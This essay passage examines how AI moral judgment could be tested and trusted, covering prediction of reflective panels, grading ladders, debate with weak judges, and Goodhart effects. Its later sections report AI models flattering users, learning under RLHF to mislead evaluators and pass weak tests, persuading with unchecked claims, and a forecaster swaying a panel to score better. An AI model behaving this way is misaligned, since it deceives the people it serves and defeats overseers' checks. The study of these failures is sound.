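If a machine passed the test on a hundred new questions, a critic could say that it had shown itself to be a good sociologist but not a good moral judge. An abolitionist in 1850 who knew her neighbours well might have forecast correctly that a weekend of discussion would leave most slaveholders' views unchanged, but her accuracy would not have shown whether slavery was wrong. Steve Bickley, an economist in Brisbane, similarly warns about the survey experiments that predicting people's responses is not the same as understanding people.

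A defender of the fixed-computation view can answer that the two skills become the same as reflection gets longer and better. Knowing which authors are famous would help someone forecast which of a hundred new proofs mathematicians will accept a month from now. To forecast well which ones they will still accept in ten years, that person would need the mathematical skill to see which proofs contain errors. Similarly, forecasting the results of long and careful moral reflection would require recognising which arguments survive every objection.

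The reply is reasonable, but it depends on what changes people's minds during reflection. If a panel mostly follows its most confident speaker, the test mainly measures how well a forecaster understands group behavior. A tester could check by giving the same question to several panels and changing who presents each side. A high score is better evidence of skill at ethics if the panels' conclusions depend on the arguments rather than on who presents them.

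A machine can also match people's verdicts while reading the cases differently. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), people and models rated the character of someone who either stayed silent or reported something. The models' average ratings across the four versions of the case correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95, though four points are limited evidence of agreement. People rated the person's concern for others no higher when he reported than when he stayed silent, but every model rated it higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on the rating scale. A machine that misreads motives like this could badly mispredict a panel's judgment once the panel learned why the person had reported.

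*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) gives a starker example with GPT-4o mini, a small, now outdated model. People rated someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves at 2.56, which is clearly good. When the researchers changed "things for themselves" to "food for their children", people's rating fell to −0.32, while the model's rose slightly, from 3.7 to 3.81. Much of reflection is noticing details like the children, so a forecaster that relies on how a case sounds overall will miss the changes of mind that matter most.

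### Philosophy that people would endorse

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing only for himself, explains in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* why anyone would want a machine with this skill. By "human-like philosophy" he means the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. People learn words such as "honest" from familiar cases and then have to decide how they apply to unfamiliar ones. Advanced AI systems will have to extend human concepts to many unfamiliar cases, some too complicated for humans to follow, without being able to ask people.

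He says "human-like" rather than "correct" because he thinks there may be no objectively correct way to do it. His example is whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. Existing moral practice might extend to that case in several ways, none of them the single right one. People could still care a lot that an AI extends it in their way, even if they couldn't say what their way is. The prediction test assumes a similar situation, in which the answers exist only as conclusions people would reach.

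Carlsmith separates the capability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects capability to arrive more or less by default, since a system that surpasses people at everything will also be able to work out how people would extend their ethics. His main worry is that the system won't act on that understanding. The prediction test measures only capability. A con artist may be better than anyone at forecasting what his victims will think once they have had time to reflect, and use those forecasts to leave before then. Even a machine with the best forecasts could give self-serving advice, so the tester would also need to watch how it behaves when it advises people.

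Carlsmith is also sceptical that any later result can settle ethical questions. We can observe how moral opinion changes and where people come to agree, but he thinks whether they are right is a separate question, and their agreement feels to him much less like ground truth than a forecast coming true does. However, he also holds that an AI needs to do philosophy in a way people would endorse, and for that purpose, how people's views change on reflection is the right thing to study.

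### Reflection that nobody has finished

The standard here is what people would judge after ideal reflection, with every relevant fact and argument, unlimited time and no bias. Nobody has ever observed such judgments. A deliberative poll shows only what some people think after a weekend or so of discussion.

A tester could approach the ideal in stages. Suppose approval of experiments on pigs is 60 percent at first, 50 percent after a day, 45 percent after a weekend and 42.5 percent after a month of evening meetings. Each change is half the size of the one before, so approval seems to be heading for 40 percent. If a machine trained only on one-day changes also forecast the one-month result well, it would be reasonable to trust its forecast for a year.

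But opinions may not settle so smoothly, because one new argument can start them changing again. Locke's readers needed to accept tolerance for other religions before many people could see the case for tolerating atheists. If a group had met for a month in 1690, its opinions would probably have levelled off well short of that second step, and a forecaster who extended the curve would have been confidently wrong. The claim that a machine is better than people at ethics is mostly about steps like the second one, where the tester has no later judgment to compare with the forecast.

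The result of reflection may also depend on the order in which people hear the arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of cases affected even philosophers' verdicts. Suppose one panel hears the arguments for using pigs first and ends at 55 percent support, while another hears the arguments against first and ends at 45. A machine that forecast both figures exactly would score perfectly on both. But if the underlying standard is fixed, at most one panel has found out what it implies.

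A tester could respond by relying only on results that don't depend on the route people take in reflecting. For example, they could run ten panels with different speakers, briefing materials and orders of argument. If all ten ended with 43 to 47 percent in favor, people's reflective judgment would be fairly well defined, and a machine could be right or wrong about it. If the results ranged from 30 to 70 percent, there might be no definite judgment to predict. A supporter of the fixed-computation view could say that the panels stopped too early, but this reply is weak without a way to show that they did.

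Reflection can lead people to different conclusions depending on the route it takes, which is a particular problem for a machine that consults them. Carlsmith describes an AI that can tell that people will give one answer if it words a question one way and the opposite answer if it words it another way. Asking them doesn't settle the matter, because the AI has already chosen the answer by choosing the wording. A system that is very good at predicting what people would judge on reflection will often be in this position.

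### Whose reflection

Different people may also reach different conclusions on reflection. Carlsmith compares the question of whose version of philosophy an AI should follow to the question of whom it should be aligned to, and he takes no firm position beyond assuming that it will be some human or group of humans. A tester needs a more specific answer, since she has to decide whom to invite.

If she invited people from many countries, current models would probably struggle to forecast their judgments. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, and asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average. The models estimated the differences between societies at about half their measured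 size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in the first two. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the difference between them.

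When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. So a model asked to predict what "people" would judge might instead predict what Americans would. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a related study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others. The samples from the 90 societies were not nationally representative, and on average 70 percent of respondents were students. But Eriksson and colleagues found that student averages and full-sample averages were almost identical, and telling GPT-5 to estimate students' ratings hardly improved its estimates.

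A tester could accept the variety and score the machine separately for each group, which would be a fair test of forecasting. But if Swedes and Saudis still disagreed after a month of reflection, accurate forecasts for both wouldn't settle which group the machine should agree with. This isn't a problem for someone who thinks each group's values set its own standard. On Yudkowsky's view, the test should work best on questions where reflection leads the groups to agree.

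### When reflection goes wrong

On a moral realist view, people can still be wrong after they have finished reflecting. Some clergymen who used the Bible to defend slavery had studied the question for years and became more certain as a result. If a panel's members share a false assumption, they may carefully work out its implications and end up further from the truth than when they started.

A machine that knew the moral facts could therefore fail the test. In 2018, the forecaster that knew every correct answer and assumed that everyone would be certain of it failed in a similar way. Its errors were far larger than those of a forecaster that always said 50 percent, and it did better than guessing only when it allowed for people's doubts and mistakes. To score well, a machine with perfect moral knowledge would likewise have to predict the mistakes people will make instead of always giving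 the right answer.

A realist can still treat reflection as useful evidence if it usually brings people closer to the truth. Evans and colleagues could check this because their questions, such as how much a whale weighs, had known answers. Slow judgments were more accurate on average than quick ones, although by less than the team had hoped. To rely on a panel's reflective judgments about pigs, a realist has to assume that extra time also improves moral judgment, which nobody can check against known answers.

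## Can skill proven in checkable fields be trusted in ethics?

People often trust someone's judgment on questions nobody can check because that person has done well on questions that can be checked. For example, a patient whose illness no test can confirm will still prefer a doctor who has usually been right about illnesses that tests can confirm. In an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, the writer Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan for AIs to earn trust on ethics in this way, and another in which philosophers grade AIs that then grade better ones. The author thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Even if it can't, the author expects AIs to come closer to those answers than people do.

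### Shulman's proposal

The first plan comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies how advanced AI could change society. It has three steps:

1. Developers train several extremely capable AIs to form beliefs in different ways. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, another on general principles, and another on finding the simplest theory that fits the data.
2. They score each AI on questions with known answers, in fields such as mathematics, physics and forecasting.
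3. They put the moral questions to the AI that did best, and trust its answers.

Shulman explained the idea in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. His rules resemble ones scientists already use, such as stating a hypothesis before collecting data. He says that only about half the studies in prestigious journals hold up when repeated, while studies that a journal accepted on the basis of such a plan hold up about as often as they should. Another of his rules is that a judge should imagine a dispute with the political sides swapped. This would clearly help in ethics, because it exposes people who excuse their friends for things they would condemn in their enemies.

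Shulman wants the rules to be few and simple, since a long enough list could contain all the answers to the test. Testing fewer candidate sets of rules also leaves less room for luck. If a thousand sets each gave random answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, about one would get 17 or more right. Shulman suggests giving an AI only the evidence available in 1900 and seeing whether it predicts quantum mechanics, but history offers few hard questions with known answers, and they overlap. For example, an AI that has learned the right answers about quantum mechanics has also had a large hint about nuclear weapons.

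He expects better reasoning to change moral views partly by removing bad arguments about facts. For example, people who opposed letting women into a profession used to argue that women didn't want to enter it, which, as he points out, would make a ban pointless. This is the most convincing part of the proposal, because an AI with an excellent record on facts would deserve trust on the factual questions in a moral dispute, just as a good forecaster would.

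### The argument from evolution

Bentham's Bulldog defends the rest of the proposal with an analogy to evolution. Evolution favoured general intelligence because it helped people survive and reproduce, not because it solved philosophical puzzles, but people later used it to learn some philosophy. If that knowledge was a side effect, developers who aim for it directly should be able to do better. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that people know many things they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after they pass beyond the edge of the visible universe.

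A reader replied on Forethought's site that people know about those stars because a precise, well-supported physical theory implies that nothing special happens at the edge. This is a good reply, because belief in the stars extends a tested theory a little further, and ethics has no such theory.

A better example in the essay is average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average happiness. Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophers plausibly know that this view is false. If everyone alive were in agony, the view implies that adding people in slightly milder agony would improve matters, because it would raise the average. Working out this implication takes only general reasoning, which developers can test in other fields. But rejecting the view also requires being sure that adding people in agony is not an improvement, which is a moral intuition.

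### Starting intuitions

Two AIs could do equally well on every checkable question and still disagree about ethics. One might start from the belief that an animal's pain matters as much as the same pain in a person, and the other from the belief that it matters only as far as people care about it. If both reason perfectly, the first will condemn factory farming and the second will permit it wherever people don't mind. No proof, forecast or measurement would favour either belief, and further reasoning would only make each AI more consistent.

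*MoralReason* (2025) describes training language models to reason as utilitarians, as deontologists or in terms of virtue, and then to apply the chosen framework to new situations. A model that learns to do this well has become better at reasoning from a framework that somebody else chose.

How far a good record in checkable fields is evidence of skill in ethics depends on whether good reasoning and good moral intuitions go together. Suppose that 20 out of 100 AIs start from the right moral intuitions. If those 20 are no better than the rest at mathematics and forecasting, the AI with the best record has a 20 percent chance of being one of them, the same as an AI picked at random. If instead half of the 20 pass a demanding test in those fields and only a quarter of the other 80 do, then 10 of the 30 that pass, or 33 percent, have the right intuitions.

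Bentham's Bulldog raises the objection about intuitions in the essay and partly answers it by arguing that human intuitions often go wrong because of biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem too big to picture, which a superintelligent AI presumably wouldn't have. This is plausible for scale, since someone who would pay the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000 is making a kind of mistake that also shows up in tests on quantities. But the two AIs that disagree about animals may have the same accurate beliefs about how many animals there are and how much they suffer.

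One suggestion in the discussion on Forethought's site was to test the AIs on philosophical cases where people are already confident of the answer, as well as on checkable questions. Another was to ask whether the AIs' basic philosophical rules seem plausible in their own right. Both tests would help remove an AI with monstrous starting points, but they would also remove one with correct starting points that struck people as wrong, as respect for animals might have in many earlier societies.

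Some experimental evidence bears on the worry that careful reasoning only makes errors coherent. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), models labelled moral questions themselves, using a method that favours labels that fit together, and then trained on those labels. On most tasks they did as well as models trained on labels from people, so coherence did not lead them to strange views. This is probably because they had learned from human writing, and making their views more consistent brought out the views that most of that writing shares. The method would probably also have brought out any mistake that the writing shared.

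### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

Shulman's proposal works only if skill transfers from fields with checkable answers to fields without them. Researchers have tested a modest version of this by training a language model on problems whose final answers a program can check, then measuring whether it improves at tasks no program can check.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model that had no earlier training in conversation. One copy trained on mathematics problems with checked answers. The other trained on open-ended requests, and its replies were scored by a separate model that had learned which replies people prefer. The researchers then tested both copies on mathematics and on two sets of open-ended requests, where another language model judged how often their replies beat those of a reference model.

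| Training | Mathematics, correct (%) | Open-ended requests, AlpacaEval (% won) | Open-ended requests, Arena-Hard (% won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with checked answers | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Open-ended requests scored by a preference model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics helped a great deal with open-ended requests, but much less than training on such requests did. A model of the same size that trained on 46 times as many questions with known answers, from many subjects, didn't close the gap either, winning 30.3 and 65.0 percent. Skill transferred much better in the other direction. The copy that trained on open-ended requests, without ever seeing a correct answer, was nearly as good at mathematics as the copy that trained on mathematics.

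Part of the gap may arise because the model used in training and the model used as judge favor similar answers, since the first learned human preferences and the second imitates them. Yin and colleagues found that most of the gap on Arena-Hard remained after they discounted length and formatting, so those two features don't explain most of it. Still, a judge can prefer a wrong answer to a moral question, and none of these figures measures whether such answers are correct.

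Other studies disagree about how well these skills transfer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that models trained only on mathematics, with rewards for correct answers, generalised well to other subjects, while models that learned by copying worked solutions did not. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that skills from checkable training did not generalise to open-ended tasks such as writing emails and outlining essays. The results probably differ partly because the studies tested different tasks. The first study's subjects included coding and logic, which also have checkable answers, so doing well on them is weaker evidence about ethics than writing a good essay outline would be.

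Even between checkable tasks, skill sometimes fails to transfer. According to *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), a model can reason validly and score well in training, but its way of reasoning can still fail on new kinds of problems. This is a difficulty for Shulman's proposal, because the winning AI might have won through habits that work only on the kinds of questions in the test. Developers could guard against this by choosing the winner on some fields and then testing it on others they had held back. If the same AI kept winning in many fields, it would be more reasonable to expect it to do well in ethics, though it could still fail there.

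*MoReBench* (2025), which introduced the benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas with philosophers' rubrics, reports that models' scores in mathematics, coding and science did not predict their scores on the dilemmas. At face value, this counts against the idea that skill in those fields carries over to ethics, but the benchmark could easily hide a real relationship because its scores depend so much on how the rubrics are worded. Zhu and Lazar found that rewriting the overly specific rubric points raised models' scores sharply.

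The other study, *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), found that training on code improved a model's moral reasoning on a test in English but not in other languages, partly because of how the models handled non-English questions. Compassion for animals, which the researchers had instilled earlier with specially chosen text, carried over better between languages. This is a small hint that a model can acquire values and reasoning skill separately, as the two imaginary AIs did.

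### Grading from one generation to the next

The essay's other plan, which Bentham's Bulldog calls an escalating ladder, does not need checkable answers. Philosophers write tests and grade AIs on how well they do philosophy, and developers modify the AIs until they are somewhat better than most philosophers. Those AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after it. The idea resembles older proposals in AI safety. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes recursive reward modelling, a 2018 proposal in which models that have learned to predict human preferences help train more capable models.

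The ladder works only if people can recognise philosophy that is better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog argues that they can, since it is easier to see that Derek Parfit's philosophy was very good than to match it. A commenter on Forethought's site found this far from obvious. Bentham's Bulldog has a point, because a reader can follow a distinction that she would never have thought of. But readers who recognise Parfit's skill usually recognise Christine Korsgaard's as well, and the two disagreed about a great deal. For the ladder to lead to moral truth, graders must also be able to tell which of two skilled philosophers is right.

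The plan asks graders to reward skill and ignore whether they agree with the conclusion, except when it is so wrong that the reasoning must have gone badly astray. In an experiment in the *MoReBench* paper, one group of experts wrote high-quality arguments for one conclusion on each of 30 dilemmas, and another group wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusion. Their average scores on the paper's rubric were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. The researchers were understandably pleased, because they wanted a rubric that didn't favour either side, but a grader could not use it to find out which side was right.

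Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers, in which case the ladder would never settle their dispute. The author hopes that enough skill makes some moral truths clear, as enough competence in biology makes it clear that evolution happened. However, biologists had fossils and breeding experiments to study, and skill at judging evidence helps most when such evidence is available.

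### Ten steps

Suppose that at each step the graders have a 95 percent chance of rewarding the right thing, which is being right about ethics, rather than something close to it, such as sounding like a careful philosopher. If the steps are independent and a lost target stays lost, the chance that ten steps all keep it is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

| Chance of keeping the target at each step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
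|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

For a 95 percent chance of success over ten steps, each step would need to be about 99.5 percent reliable.

The 60 percent figure depends on its assumptions. If the only danger were a flaw in the taste of the human philosophers who start the process, any error would enter at the first step, and the chance of success would stay at 95 percent. Later generations might also correct an earlier mistake. If each generation that inherited the wrong target had a one in ten chance of finding the right one again, the chance of success after ten steps would be 73 percent instead of 60. But such a generation would need a reason to abandon the standard its teachers had used to grade it.

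To check whether an AI had drifted from sound moral judgment, developers could ask every generation the same few hundred settled moral questions and stop development if the answers changed. This would catch an AI that had begun to defend slavery. But an AI that had learned to value clever argument over truth might still answer every settled question correctly and go wrong only on the disputed ones.

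Researchers could also run separate ladders, with Kantians grading at the bottom of one and utilitarians at the bottom of another. If both ended with the same verdict on eating animals, that would be interesting, although the AIs might share errors from the text they all learned from. If the verdicts were far apart, at least one would be wrong, assuming the question has one answer, but nobody would know which.

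A third check is to plant mistakes. Testers could give each generation of graders some arguments with an invented fact or a broken inference and count how many the graders miss. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses error rates like these to let a person rely on a stronger model. The person accepts a claim only after it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it passes false claims. If each check passes at most 20 percent of false claims and the checks fail independently, three together pass at most 0.8 percent. To measure that 20 percent, testers need claims they know to be false. They can write these as needed about facts and logic, but the only moral claims they could safely label false are those everyone agrees are false.

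Finally, people could skip the intermediate generations and grade the latest AIs themselves. If philosophers rated the fifth generation worse than the fourth, but the fourth rated it better, either the AIs' standard had changed or the philosophers could no longer follow the work. Finding out which would require knowing how well weak judges can assess strong systems.

### Judges weaker than the systems they judge

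Researchers test this by having a weaker person or model judge a stronger model's claims on questions with known answers. One method is debate, in which two strong AIs argue for opposite answers and the judge picks a side. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked members of the public to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of these judges started with a false general belief about the topic. In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after judges read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. A single adviser made no real difference (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after).

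This is encouraging, because debate helped people overcome a mistaken belief. But 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and a ladder that requires 95 percent reliability at each step would need far better graders. Pooling the judges' votes, with more weight on confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent.

AI judges gained less, which is a bigger problem for the ladder because AIs do the grading after the first step. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that could be chance. The results were more worrying when Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a false general belief before judging. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13.1 percent before the debate to 8.1 percent after it, and GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7 to 5.6 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 3.5 to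 20.2 percent. An AI grader that had inherited a wrong moral starting point would be in a similar position, and arguments from better systems might make it more confident in its mistake.

Using different models as judges helped. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges who were right gave up the correct answer during discussion 16.5 percent of the time, while outvoted judges who were wrong adopted it 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models, outvoted judges gave up the correct answer 11.1 percent of the time and adopted it 27.8 percent of the time. These results are a reason to avoid using identical graders within a generation of a ladder.

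Debate may also depend on what the judge can check. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged whether a stronger model's solutions to coding and logic problems were correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judges did better when a critic also assessed the solution than when they had input only from the model that proposed it. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, the judges checked less when there was a critic, and debate made no difference. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

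A critic who says that a program fails on a particular input gives the judge something it can check, even if the judge could never have written the program. A moral critic can do the same by pointing out a contradiction or a false statistic. But if the critic says that an argument gives too little weight to people who are not yet born, the judge has to decide how much weight they deserve, and a weaker judge can rely only on its own moral judgment. Elasky and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis, still to be tested, that their results extend to fields without a programmatic check.

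## What happens when a machine is trained to score well on a substitute?

A developer with a good test of moral judgment would be tempted to train on it. Developers already train language models partly by reinforcing the kinds of answers that people, or models that imitate people, rate highly. If agreement with philosophers became the accepted sign of a good moral judge, companies would train their models to agree with philosophers, and a high score would no longer mean what it had before.

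### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity used for control "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it." The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops tracking quality once people optimise for it. For example, exam results are a fair guide to what pupils know until a school's funding depends on them and teachers start drilling pupils on past papers.

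*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes at least four ways that raising a score on a substitute measure can fail to serve the real goal. Most simply, the measure may only partly reflect the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. A measure can also work well over its usual range and fail at extremes. Or the measure and the goal can share a cause, so that raising the measure does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are long because they are informative. A system that learns to write longer answers to raise its score may not write more informative ones. Finally, a capable system might manipulate the measure deliberately.

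### Choosing the best of 1,000

Suppose a machine writes 1,000 answers to a moral question, and suppose that some answers really are better than others. A judge gives each answer a score, which is its quality plus its persuasiveness:

$$S = Q + P$$

Suppose an answer's quality and persuasiveness both follow normal distributions (bell curves), with standard deviations of 1 and *s* respectively. The two are independent, so a persuasive answer is no more likely than another to be good. The developer keeps the answer with the highest score.

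The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. A judge who could see quality directly would therefore pick an answer with a quality of 3.24. If *s* = 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the winning score is about 4.58. Quality and persuasiveness contribute equally to it, so the winner's expected quality is 2.29. In general, it is

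$$\frac{3.24}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

| Spread of persuasiveness (*s*) | Quality of the best of 1,000 | Quality of the best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the judge sees quality itself) | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

If persuasiveness varies three times as much as quality, the highest-scoring answer is only about 1.0 standard deviation better than average but 9.2 points more persuasive. Choosing from a million answers instead adds only another 0.5 to its quality and another 4.6 to its persuasiveness. Training does not literally choose among finished answers, but it similarly pushes a model toward whatever raises the score.

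The table is fairly reassuring because harder selection still improves quality, but this result depends on the errors following a bell curve, or normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that such errors produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. It also shows that when errors have fatter tails, with extreme values much more common, higher scores can go with lower quality among the top-scoring answers.

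Let *s* = 1 again, but suppose that two of the 1,000 answers contain a trick, such as an invented quotation from a revered philosopher, that adds 10 points to an answer's score regardless of its quality. One of those two will almost certainly win, and the winner's expected quality falls from 2.3 to 0.4. If the machine uses the trick mainly in answers that are otherwise weak, the winner will probably be worse than an answer picked at random.

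### Persuasion

How much this matters depends on how large *s* is for real judges. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The table compares their shifts in agreement with those of people who chatted with an AI about something neutral.

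| Persuader | Average shift toward the stance (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. In the fourth experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more to Save the Children than the comparison group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

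The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when a persuader was inaccurate. The correlation between the share of false claims and the feeling that the other party had made things up was 0.05.

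The experiments show that how strong and informative people find a case is a poor guide to whether its claims are true. They don't show that the AI talked people into wrong opinions, because the policy questions had no agreed answers and the AI was instructed to persuade. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a rating taken right after a conversation measures persuasion near its peak.

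### Flattery

A machine can also win approval by telling people they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In the 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's vote was that the poster was in the wrong. The models' answers described the poster as not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

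Forum votes can be wrong, and the models may sometimes have been right. The preprint's experiments are better evidence. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering AI. Those who got the flattering one thought themselves more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers about 9 percent higher in quality. Because the AIs were assigned at random, the kind of AI must have caused these differences. A developer who trained on those ratings would have been training for flattery.

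Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions. When a user kept pushing wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the version without special instructions and 8.7 percent for the most flattering version. In a study of 200 people discussing policy, participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they didn't rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, so more flattery doesn't always earn more approval. Satisfaction also doesn't measure correctness, since someone can reasonably find a correct adviser unpleasant.

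What human ratings reward depends heavily on the raters and the instructions they get. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of ratings that developers can train on. It measured how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did, minus how often it agreed less. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and ties were the most common result in all three. Agreement is often appropriate, so gaps this small are weak evidence that raters simply like flattery.

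When the user made an invalid moral claim, however, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote on answers to their own questions. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries to capture diverse values. A language model decided which moral claims were invalid. Its labels matched people's in about 92 percent of the cases the researchers checked, but measuring flattery about ethics this way still requires first judging which moral claims are invalid.

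### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human ratings makes a model more misleading, which persuasion and flattery alone do not show. It used questions with known answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to raise the score its answers get from a second model, which has learned from human ratings.

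In one task, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. After the model was trained with a general scoring model, people approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. When the model was wrong, people accepted its answer 46.7 percent of the time before training and 70.2 percent afterwards. The model learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. On a programming task, it learned to write programs that passed the simple tests people tried but still contained errors.

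In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in this set-up. The code cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88 percent of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and it never gave the scoring model the story. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent and the gaming disappeared. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though the gaming did not come back. They re-ran only one of the three settings, without the human judges. They accept that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead, but think the original experiment provides little evidence about how often that happens.

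The criticism is probably right about ordinary training, where developers can give the scorer the story. But the flawed version, in which a scorer without the story could judge only how convincing an argument sounded, may be the better comparison for ethics. A moral scorer can check an argument's facts and logic, but it has no equivalent of the story for checking how much weight the argument gives to a promise or an animal's pain.

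### What optimisation does to agreement and convergence

If developers train a machine to match a panel's recorded verdicts, the best it can do is copy them. A machine that started out more accurate than the panel would lose that advantage as its agreement with the panel rose toward 100 percent, while the developers would see what looked like steady progress.

When people do the judging, a machine can also raise its score by persuading them. Ratings like those that Dillion and colleagues collected for GPT-4o's advice would make an obvious training target, and it may be easier to raise them by sounding thoughtful than by being right. Blind review has the same weakness once a developer trains on past reviews, because the machine can learn which arguments reviewers tend to accept.

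Agreement between models is even easier to produce artificially. If a developer rewards ten models for matching the majority of the ten, they will soon agree, but their agreement will not be evidence about the right answer. A machine rewarded for predicting public opinion could score well by favouring whichever view is easier to defend in terms of harm and fairness.

### Forecasts that come true because of the forecaster

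The prediction test looks safer, because the answer comes from people who reflect after the machine has made its forecast. But the machine may be able to influence those people. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a simple formula for an outcome that drifts toward a forecast. Applied to a panel, let *p* be the share that would approve of a practice if the machine had no influence, *f* the machine's forecast, and α the strength of its influence, from 0 to 1. The share that actually approves is

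$$r = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)p$$

and the squared error that the tester records is

$$(f-r)^2 = (1-\alpha)^2(f-p)^2$$

Suppose 45 percent of a panel would approve of experiments on pigs after reflecting without the machine. A good forecaster that doesn't influence the panel predicts 47 percent, and its squared error is 0.0004. A poor one predicts 60 percent but moves the panel nine-tenths of the way toward its forecast, so 58.5 percent approve and its squared error is about 0.0002. The poor forecaster gets the better score, and the tester can't tell from the scores that it did so by changing the panel's views.

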